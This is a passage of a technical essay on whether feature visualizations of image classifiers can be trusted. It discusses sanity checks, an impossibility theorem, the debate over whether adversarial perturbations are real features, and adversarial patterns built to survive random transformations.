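A score of 1 means that visualizations of cats resemble photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that the visualizations resemble photographs of cats only as much as photographs of pizza do. If cat photographs had a similarity of 0.40 to one another (S) and 0.30 to pizza photographs (D), and the visualizations had a similarity of 0.31 to cat photographs (V), the score would be 0.1. The largest layer has 802,816 values, and comparing all the photographs in the test collection would have taken about 1,800 years, so the study used a sample.

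The score stayed close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Low scores in the early layers might not matter much, since a good drawing of a cat can have unnatural colours and textures. But the low scores extend into the middle of the network, where earlier work had found detectors for parts of objects. A cat visualization should presumably activate the same ear and paw detectors as a photograph of a cat.

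An ordinary change of subject or source is not enough to explain the visualizations' low scores. Geirhos and colleagues measured S and D again with two other sets of photographs. One contains new pictures of the same classes, on which networks are 10 to 15 percent less accurate. The other contains only objects that belong to none of the network's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same kind of object still resembled one another much more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

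They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A cat visualization could have odd colours that make it less similar to every photograph, and still share some activity specifically with photographs of cats. Comparing cat visualizations with photographs of pizza would help to separate the two effects, but the check doesn't include this comparison. The score also counts all the activity in a layer, whether or not it affects the "cat" output. A low score makes it more likely that a visualization is an adversarial artifact, but a researcher would have to trace which activity raises the "cat" output to show that it is one.

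A good score can be misleading too. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, although the cow has no effect on the unit. This problem is especially relevant to VITAL, which matches an image's internal activity to that of real photographs and so should do well on the check almost by design. Görgün and colleagues recognized the problem and give the example of a neuron that detects ears, where photographs that excite it also activate a channel in the preceding layers that responds to the background. They address this by weighting each part of the activity by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron under study, which largely removes the background from the image. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

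Geirhos and his co-authors also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show whatever they like, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. An outside inspector therefore can't rely on visualizations alone.

### What can a maximum tell us?

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what feature visualization could guarantee if the optimization worked perfectly. Suppose it finds the input x_max that excites a unit most and the input x_min that excites it least, and the researcher also learns the unit's responses to them, f_max and f_min. How well can the researcher predict the unit's response f(x) to a new input x?

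One safe strategy is always to guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. This guess can never be wrong by more than half the range:

largest possible error = (f_max − f_min)/2

They prove that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that f is a neural network. For any unit and any rule that turns the two inputs and two responses into predictions, there is a possible unit with the same responses to those inputs for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

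Two simple functions are enough to prove it. Suppose that two units respond only to the average brightness of a picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

| Average brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A black picture gives the lowest response in both units and a white picture gives the highest, so perfect optimization can return the same results for both. But a medium grey picture gives 0 in one unit and 1 in the other, so any single prediction for grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The researcher can't tell from these results whether the response to grey is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

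Stronger assumptions about the unit help surprisingly little:

| What the researcher knows about f | Can the response be predicted accurately? | Is it closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimize error | no | can't tell |
| It consists of straight pieces | no | can't tell |
| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | no | can't tell |
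| It is convex, or bowl-shaped | no | can't tell |
| It never changes faster than a known rate L | no | can tell only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | not in general | not in general |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | yes | can tell |
| It is constant | yes | no difference |

For convex functions, the guaranteed error might shrink from half the range to a quarter of it, but no further. A limit L on the rate of change helps only if it prevents the response from climbing from its minimum to its maximum within half the distance between the two inputs. Adversarial examples show that an ordinary network's response can change greatly over a very short distance, so its L is large. Adversarial training makes a network's response steadier, which may partly explain why Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found the visualizations of such a network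 more helpful.

Weighted sums are the most instructive case, because it seems that optimization should reveal everything about such a simple unit. Suppose that a picture has just two pixels, with brightness p and q, and consider two units:

f₁ = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − q)

f₂ = 0.01p + 0.99(1 − q)

Both units respond most strongly when p is white and q is black, and most weakly when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, f₁ is 0.99 and f₂ is 0.01, because the first unit depends almost entirely on p and the second almost entirely on q. Yet their optimized images are identical. The problem of the bird and the branch therefore arises even when everything in the image raises the response. We could tell which pixel matters from the gradient, but not from the finished image.

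The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance. Units A and B are both possible, but training could produce units like A much more often, and then a researcher who always guessed A would usually be right. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks contain misleading units, because answering that would require a much better theory of what training produces.

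They did find preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started the optimization from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People had been better at predicting a unit's responses when its gradient turned less during the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). The relation weakened when they included later steps, and another measure of how straight the path was showed no significant relation.

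### Does averaging over transformations escape the theorem?

The transformation test maximizes a unit's average response over many versions of an image. That average is still a function with a maximum, and the brightness units show that the theorem still applies. Shifting, rotating or rescaling a picture hardly changes its average brightness, and neither does random noise, which mostly cancels out. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 at each of 150,528 values changes the average brightness by only about 0.0005. So the white picture passes the test for both units, and the researcher still can't predict how either will respond to grey.

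Averaging provides a little more information, because it describes a whole neighbourhood of an image instead of a single point. Suppose that responses range from 0 to 1 and average 0.9 over all the transformed versions of an image. Then at least 80 percent of those versions must produce a response above 0.5. But the neighbourhood is that of the optimized image, and natural photographs may be far from it. The low scores in the middle layers of GoogLeNet suggest that they often are.

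The averaged maximum is also a worse guide to the unit's actual maximum. In the FlexiViT experiments described earlier, transformations reduced the response to the optimized images by more than half. That loss may be acceptable, because the highest peaks could well be artifacts. But the researcher is then assuming which peaks matter, and can't confirm that assumption from the maximum alone.

A unit may also respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A single image optimized to activate this neuron could easily show only one of these, however many transformations it survived. Optimizing several images at once, with a reward for making them different, can reveal more of them. For the curve detectors, this procedure kept producing curves, which is reasonable evidence that nothing unrelated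 activates those neurons about as strongly.

### Visualizations as hypotheses

People who use feature visualization can accept most of these findings, because they needed the images only to suggest ideas to test by other means. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already written in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

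The curve detectors are a good example of this approach. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and his colleagues recall that they understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, then spent months investigating them. The later tests could have refuted their first impression but largely confirmed it. For instance, many of the photographs that most activated one neuron showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector, but tests with drawings of isolated curves ruled that out.

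More recently, *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared two methods of finding the direction in a network that corresponds to a concept such as "boat" or "horse". Optimized images suggested that the directions from one method encoded more of the background, such as the water around boats and the grass around horses. This is a useful hypothesis that could be tested, for example, by removing the water from photographs of boats and measuring how the network's activity along the "boat" direction changes.

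Looking at the photographs that excite a unit most is only a first check. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their theorem extends to these photographs, because two units can share the same top five or ten and respond very differently to the rest. Stronger checks use photographs from the unit's whole range of responses, as Cammarata did with his 800 images, or change one thing in a picture at a time.

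Checks like these can rule out false hypotheses but can't produce ones that nobody has thought of. If random shifts erase the camera grid from the heron unit's visualization, nobody looking at the image will think to test for one. How serious this problem is depends on how much real networks rely on patterns that people can't see.

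## Are adversarial perturbations features of the data?

An adversarial perturbation, the small change that turns a photograph into an adversarial example, looks like noise to people. If it reflects only a quirk of one network, a researcher can leave it out of a feature visualization without losing anything. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many perturbations instead consist of patterns that occur in ordinary photographs and help predict the right label. Their experiments started a long dispute, which has produced the best evidence on how much classifiers rely on patterns people can't see.

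### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with a label y of either +1 or −1. They rescale each feature f so that its values f(x) over the images x in the data have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

the average of y · f(x) over the data is at least ρ

A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is also *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

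the average of [ the minimum over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is at least γ

A *useful non-robust feature* meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ, including zero, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for usefulness, so it doesn't discourage the classifier from relying on such features.

These definitions depend on the data and the allowed changes, not on any trained network. In the heron example, the dawn grain is a useful non-robust feature if a small change can reverse it, even though the heron unit never uses it on natural photographs. The camera grid isn't one, because it doesn't predict herons in general.

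Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the images of two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. In a direction where the clouds are narrow, even a small difference between the classes is informative, so the best classifier gives that direction a large weight. An attacker who can move an image equally far in any direction then does the most damage by moving it along the narrow ones. Even the best classifier is vulnerable here, because the attacker's limit is the same in every direction while the data vary more in some directions than in others.

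### Ten thousand weak cues

A feature can be both highly predictive and fragile. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 cues, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. The sign of a single cue matches the label only 51.2 percent of the time. But the average of all the cues has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the label moves it three standard deviations away from zero, and its sign is right for 99.9 percent of images.

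For comparison, take an image with one strong cue, equal to 3 times the label plus the same kind of variation.

| | One strong cue | Average of 10,000 weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy after adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to every cue | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy after shifting every cue by 0.06 against the label | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Usefulness | 0.95 | 0.95 |
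| Usefulness under the worst shift of up to 0.06 per cue | 0.93 | −0.95 |

The noise typically moves a cue about 17 times as far as the chosen shift does, but it mostly cancels out in the average, like the random pixel changes described earlier. The chosen shifts move the average from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label.

Passing a random test therefore doesn't show worst-case robustness. With noise alone, a researcher couldn't tell the two kinds of image apart. But the weak cues together contain as much information about the label as the strong cue does, so a classifier that ignored them because they are fragile would discard good evidence.

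### A training set made with a robust network

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures in ten classes. They built a new training set in four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. Run a training picture x with label y through it, and record the activity in the last layer before the class scores.
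3. Take another training picture at random and adjust it, over 1,000 gradient steps, until it produces nearly the same activity in that layer.
4. Add the adjusted picture to the new set, with the label y.

The new set should contain only the patterns that the adversarially trained network uses, because anything else in an adjusted picture comes from a random starting picture and is unrelated to the label. They made a second set in the same way with an ordinary network, then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on the original test pictures. The size of an attack below is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a picture's values. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.009.

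| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the set made with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the set made with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the pictures made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so adversarial examples can't be due to the training method alone.

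Later tests made this result look weaker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on the "robust" pictures against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The networks kept about 19 percent accuracy against attacks of size 0.5, and 12 percent when the attacker could change every value by up to 4/255. Both figures came from networks trained with random flipping, cropping and recolouring of the pictures. Without these changes, accuracy against the attack of size 0.5 fell to 8 percent.

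Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found an even larger gap. With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network but only 2 percent for a network trained on the "robust" pictures. To see what the second network had learned, they repeated the four steps with it in place of the robust network. The resulting pictures looked much like those made with an ordinary network, so the second network apparently still used fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues suggest that a robust pattern can itself contain many fragile ones, which an ordinary network can learn instead. If so, whether a pattern is robust depends partly on how a network processes the picture, and editing the pictures can't fully separate the two kinds of pattern.

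### A training set with the wrong labels

The second experiment provides stronger evidence. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a cat, for example, still looks like a cat but is now labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

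They chose the wrong class either at random or by a fixed rule. With random relabelling, a picture's visible content has almost no connection with its new label. With fixed relabelling, every cat is labelled a deer, every deer a dog, and so on, so the visible content predicts the new label perfectly but teaches the network the wrong answer. They also ran both versions on a subset of ImageNet, with photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "fish".

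| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

After training with fixed relabelling, the network gave the correct label for 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and the shifted label for 16.2 percent. Guessing would be correct for 10 percent. A network that had learned only the visible content would label every cat a deer and get almost every picture wrong.

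Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed relabelling with perturbations computed for an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the correct label 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted one 65.5 percent. Small perturbations can't change the patterns that a robust network uses very much, so this time the new network mainly had the visible content to learn from.

The new network's training data included no cats labeled "cat". It could recognize cats only because the perturbations towards "cat" contained something that unaltered pictures of cats also contain. The optimizer found these perturbations by their strong effect on the original network, so that network very probably responds to the same patterns in ordinary pictures.

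The inference has a gap. The heron unit responds to dawn grain only at strengths that natural photographs never reach. Training a second network on perturbations with very strong grain could lead it to use grain at natural strengths, even though the first network doesn't. But training doesn't push a network to connect grain with herons at strengths that never occur in the training pictures. It would be a remarkable coincidence if perturbations towards all ten classes contained predictive patterns by accident.

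### Patterns that fool several networks

The same idea could explain why adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning a perturbation computed for one network also fools another, even one with a different design. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns, including fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues interpret universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images, the same way.

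They tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-relabelling set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from that set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that design. A design that easily picks up the ResNet-50's fragile patterns from altered pictures probably learns them from natural pictures too.

Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which they don't transfer between linear and quadratic models. Transfer between two networks is therefore some evidence that they share a pattern, but the pattern need not be predictive, since both could learn the same mistake from the same data.

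How well a perturbation transfers also depends on the network used to make it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that perturbations made with a slightly robust network transfer much better than those made with an ordinary one, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. This suggests that the more robust a pattern is, the more widely networks share it. But the robustness involved is slight, and such patterns can still fool a network without changing what people see.

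### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several researchers' comments on the paper. The original team replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). According to Buckner, even commentators who began as sceptics replicated and extended the findings. But their objections narrowed the conclusions that the experiments support.

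One objection was that the altered pictures might also contain faint traces of robust features. An attack towards "frog" could imperceptibly shift the colours of every picture towards those of frogs, and a network could learn from thousands of these small shifts. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. Trained on the randomly relabelled pictures, it reached 23.5 percent on the CIFAR-10 test set. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3 percent (Goh gives 88 percent, which matches the result for the ImageNet subset). After the 10 percent expected from guessing is subtracted from both figures, leakage explains at least a quarter of the effect. It could explain more, since a deeper network might find traces that a linear classifier misses.

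Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had included fixed relabelling for this reason. In that version, the robust features lead a classifier to the wrong answer, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Goh's classifier reached 6.8 percent on it, worse than guessing, and Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7 percent.

A separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), asked what these features might look like. If a feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, and an attacker may change every input by up to ε, then

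robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (sum of the absolute weights) / (standard deviation of the sum)

For the average of the weak cues above, this gives 0.95 − 0.06/0.0316, or about −0.95. Goh looked at the main directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks vary and found none that was clearly useful but not robust. The fine-grained directions were both less robust and less useful, but adding up many of them did produce a useful non-robust feature, as in the example with 10,000 cues.

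Goh could also make a useful but non-robust feature by mixing a robust direction that predicts the label with a fragile one that doesn't. The mixture predicts the label through the robust direction, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the fragile one. Someone cleaning up an explanation could remove the fragile direction without losing any predictive information, whereas removing the weak cues would discard all the predictive information in a feature built from them.

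Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition doesn't separate the two cases, but pointed out that their experiment does. With fixed relabelling, an attack on the mixture would reverse only its useless half. A new network would then connect the useful half with the wrong class and do badly on the test pictures, but the actual network did well.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain nothing of general use. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and looked for a perturbation that makes the original network give the wrong answer while the other ten keep giving the right one. The optimizer minimizes

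L(original network, x, wrong class) + average of L(other network, x, right class)

where L is a network's error. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones. The last two columns show what a new network learned from each kind after fixed relabelling.

| Perturbations | Fool a newly trained network | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
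| Ordinary, each value changes by at most 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, total size at most 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network about 99 percent of the time, as the ordinary ones did, but they fooled almost no new networks, and new networks trained on them learned nothing about the correct labels. They are the clearest examples of adversarial artifacts in this debate. The first row shows that whether a new network relies more on fragile patterns depends on the attack. In the original experiment the new network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, but in the first row it gave the shifted label more often.

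Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. Classifying the pictures by whether they are dark or bright withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network trained until it had memorized nearly every label, including the wrong ones, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples even when the data contain no fragile patterns.

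Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data and differs elsewhere. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the results of the relabelling experiment.

Finally, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argued that the perturbations weren't necessary. Wallace trained a network only until it was about 63 percent accurate, then collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7 percent accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network that could read handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels then read 91 percent of real digits correctly.

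Wallace described this as *distillation*, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs. If a network labels green pictures as frogs, a new network trained on those mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs. Wallace concluded that the relabelled pictures in the original experiment only pass on what the first network had learned.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but denied that it undermines their claim. The experiment also worked when the two networks had different architectures, so the second network was copying features rather than weights. Those features had to be predictive, or the second network would have failed on the test images. Nakkiran's perturbations also come with labels that match the first network's outputs, yet a new network learns nothing useful from them. What a new network learns therefore depends on what the perturbations contain,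 not only on whether the labels agree with the first network.

In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues claim that fixing every bug would still leave some adversarial examples, because ordinary networks learn fragile patterns that really predict the label. They accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, produced by overfitting or other causes. They also don't attribute adversarial examples to the data alone, because a network may fail to learn a fragile pattern that the data contain.

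### Do the patterns help with anything except classification?

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a classifier but deny that this makes them real, since a classifier would also learn to rely on a meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of one class. They propose that a real feature should be useful for many kinds of learning, not just learning from labels. They also use "feature" differently, to mean a filter that turns one image into another.

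To test this, Li and colleagues trained networks on pictures that contained either robust or non-robust patterns, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that don't need labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal activity and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural pictures.

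On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio over the four methods was 0.79 for the robust pictures and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network architectures trained with labels, but poorly between different learning methods. Similarly, a contrastive network trained on patterns extracted from another contrastive network reached 60 percent accuracy, while a network trained with labels on those patterns reached only 19 percent.

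This is good evidence that fragile patterns are specific to the way a network learns. Whether that makes them unreal is partly a matter of definition. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Li and colleagues let the optimizer change the robust pictures without limit but restricted the changes in the non-robust ones to a total size of 0.5. A method trained without labels learns whatever helps it match or reconstruct pictures, so it may well miss a faint pattern laid over an unrelated photograph, however predictive that pattern is.

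The poor transfer also depended partly on how Li and colleagues built the attack. When they attacked a contrastive network with its usual objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5 to 70.3 percent, but with a simpler objective it fell to 33.2 percent. They conclude that the distinction between methods of learning is not absolute.

The relevant way of learning for explaining a particular classifier is the classifier's own. If the classifier relies on a stamped mark, an explanation that leaves the mark out is unfaithful, even though the mark is meaningless to people and useless for filling in missing patches.

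### Replications and a direct test with random transformations

Crawford and colleagues replicated both sides of the exchange in *Distill*. With ordinary perturbations, new networks reached 62.0 percent accuracy after random relabelling and 33.4 percent after fixed relabelling. With Nakkiran's perturbations, they reached 11.3 and 7.8 percent.

They then estimated how common each kind is. For every successful attack on a network, they checked whether the perturbation also changed the answers of four other networks trained in the same way, and counted it as a bug if it hardly affected those networks. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, bugs made up about 40 percent of successful attacks when each value could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2 percent at 8/255. Small attacks thus often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that the networks share. Feature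 visualization doesn't limit the size of the change, so its static might also consist mainly of shared patterns, although nobody in this exchange tested that.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that still work after being changed slightly, greatly reduced the number of bugs. But the average size of the change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 per value. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

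In another experiment, Crawford and colleagues used a test very close to the transformation test. They randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial pictures, then checked whether the network still gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Perturbations | Attacker's answer before transformation | Attacker's answer after | Original label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
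| Nakkiran's kind | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The random transformations separated the two kinds almost perfectly. They destroyed the bugs but left the shared patterns working, even though both kinds are "non-robust" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. This suggests that the transformation test can remove patterns peculiar to one network.

However, Crawford and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the network's training, which included the same kinds of transformation and so encouraged it to learn patterns that survive them. The surviving perturbations also looked nothing like the class the network assigned to them, so a transformation test that produces recognizable images must be doing more than removing bugs.

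*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. New networks reached 59 percent accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 percent, and 82 percent on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50 percent. The experiments used only random relabelling, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage Goh described.

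Mouton and colleagues also measured what networks lose without fragile patterns. On the tissue slides, ordinary networks reached 88.6 percent and adversarially trained ones 76.1 percent. When the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, ordinary networks fell to 24.9 percent and adversarially trained ones to 45.8 percent. Fragile patterns evidently help most when new images come from the same source as the training images.

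*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports that non-robust features don't always help a network that learns one class and has to reject everything else. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to fragile patterns that mislead the ordinary networks. Any two classifiers will differ on some images, so finding such images proves little by itself. But if the explanation is correct, fragile patterns affect how networks classify natural images, even when those patterns lead to a wrong answer.

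### Should researchers discard fragile patterns?

These experiments show that fragility alone is not enough to call a pattern an artifact. Some fragile patterns are artifacts, as Nakkiran showed by constructing them. Others predict the label so well that a network can learn to classify photographs from them alone, and ordinary networks very probably use them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that perturbations exploit the overlap between features when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, but the relabelling results would still need an explanation.

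A feature visualization without these patterns may correctly show what a classifier has in common with people, but it would be an incomplete account of the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both faithful to such a network and meaningful to people. This may be too pessimistic, because a researcher can measure how much a pattern matters without recognizing it. Before discarding a fragile pattern, one could check whether it also affects separately trained networks, and whether a new network trained on it can classify unaltered photographs. Nakkiran's perturbations fail both checks, while those found by an ordinary attack often pass them.

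## Can an adversarial pattern pass the transformation test?

The adversarial patterns described so far were not optimized to survive transformations. An attacker can easily optimize for this, because the random transformations used in feature visualization work just as well in an attack. If the resulting patterns survive and still mislead the network, survival alone is weak evidence of what the network relies on.

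### Expectation over transformation

A printed adversarial picture reaches a network through a camera, at an angle and in lighting that the attacker can't control. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after minor changes of this kind. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem with a method they called *expectation over transformation*. Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one and t for a random transformation. The optimizer looks for the x′ that maximizes

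average over random t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

P is the probability the network assigns to a wrong class the attacker chose. The penalty d measures how different the two transformed pictures look, using a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

The first term is the visualization objective, with the log probability of a class as the unit's response. Visualizations often include a penalty too, such as total variation, which keeps the picture smooth. The attack's penalty keeps the picture close to a particular photograph, so the two procedures differ only in their starting point and penalty.

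The attack on flat pictures even used a wider range of transformations than the 2017 visualization recipe:

| | Visualization recipe | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 5 degrees | up to 22.5 degrees |
| Scaling | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Shift | up to 24 pixels in all | anywhere within the frame |
| Brightness | unchanged | up to 0.05 lighter or darker |
| Random noise | none | standard deviation up to 0.1 |

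For solid objects, x is the colouring of the surface, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the optimizer can calculate how each surface colour affects the network's output. Before printing two objects, Athalye and colleagues also averaged over lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

| Altered item | Test | Target class | Correct class |
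|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs | 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects | 100 random views each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The simulation used ten object models, each with 20 target classes. Without the attack, the network classified about one picture in 10,000 as the target class.

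When the network didn't classify the turtle as a rifle, it most often chose "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The texture therefore probably affects something that several weapon classes share, not just the one output the optimizer was raising.

The turtle still looks like a turtle, so a pattern can pass a demanding transformation test without looking like the class it produces. But the pattern may not be an artifact in the sense used here, because the relabelling experiments suggest that the network might also respond to it in ordinary photographs of rifles. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool only one network, would make a better test case. They failed under random transformations, but they weren't optimized to survive them. Optimizing them for that would show whether a quirk of a single network can also pass the test.

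Some researchers had proposed defending networks by randomly transforming every input, in effect using the transformation test as a filter. Athalye and colleagues point out that their adversarial examples get past such defences. Attackers still use the method. *Tex3D* (2026), for example, averages over poses, distances, lighting and blur to find object textures that disrupt models controlling robots.

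### How much does a wider test rule out?

Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations. One that must survive rotations of up to 30 degrees can be smaller than one that must survive rotation, shifts and rescaling together.

The linear unit with striped weights shows why. Averaged over 16 shifts, stripes with a period of 32 pixels keep 64 percent of their amplitude, so an attacker needs a perturbation about 1.6 times as large to raise the average response by the same amount. The factor is 2.4 at a period of 24 pixels and 16 at a period of 3. At a period of 2, the stripes cancel completely, so no perturbation can raise the average response. A nonlinear unit gives the optimizer more options, but one pattern still has to work under every transformation, and a change that raises the response at one angle may lower it at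 another.

How well a pattern passes the test therefore depends on the range of transformations and on how large the pattern is allowed to be. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) held the size fixed and varied the transformations. They studied universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images. For each pattern, they made 738 randomly transformed versions, added each one to untransformed photographs, and counted the versions that still fooled the network on at least 60 percent of the photographs.

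| Transformations | Ordinary universal perturbation | Optimized to survive them |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Small changes of scale, angle and brightness | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Rotation of up to 20 degrees | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Rotation of up to 10 degrees with shifts, shearing, scaling and brightness | 0.0% | 86.4% |

The harder sets do reduce the attacker's success, but not by much. Whether the optimizer prepared for the transformations matters far more.

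A researcher might try to catch such patterns by testing them with transformations that weren't used to optimize them. This works if the optimization used a narrow set of transformations. A perturbation that Xu and Singh optimized to survive artificial fog survived it 95.2 percent of the time, but survived image compression only 3.9 percent of the time. When they instead optimized for a general mixture of changes to position, colour and fine detail, the survival rates were 78.8 percent for fog and 73.3 percent for compression, although the mixture included neither.

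Widening the test is even less of an obstacle to misleading patterns in feature visualization. To pass a wider test, an attacker needs a larger perturbation, which people may notice. A visualization usually has no limit on the size of the change, so the optimizer can make the pattern stronger. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) likewise lets the optimizer change a small area of the scene by any amount, and requires the result to work in any scene and under a wide variety of transformations. When a sticker made this way was on a table, a network classified a photograph of the scene as a toaster with 99 percent confidence.

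Widening the range of transformations doesn't make the test reliable either. Athalye and colleagues mention the extreme case of replacing every pixel with a random value, which no adversarial example can survive, but which would also destroy a photograph of a real rifle.

### One pattern for many photographs

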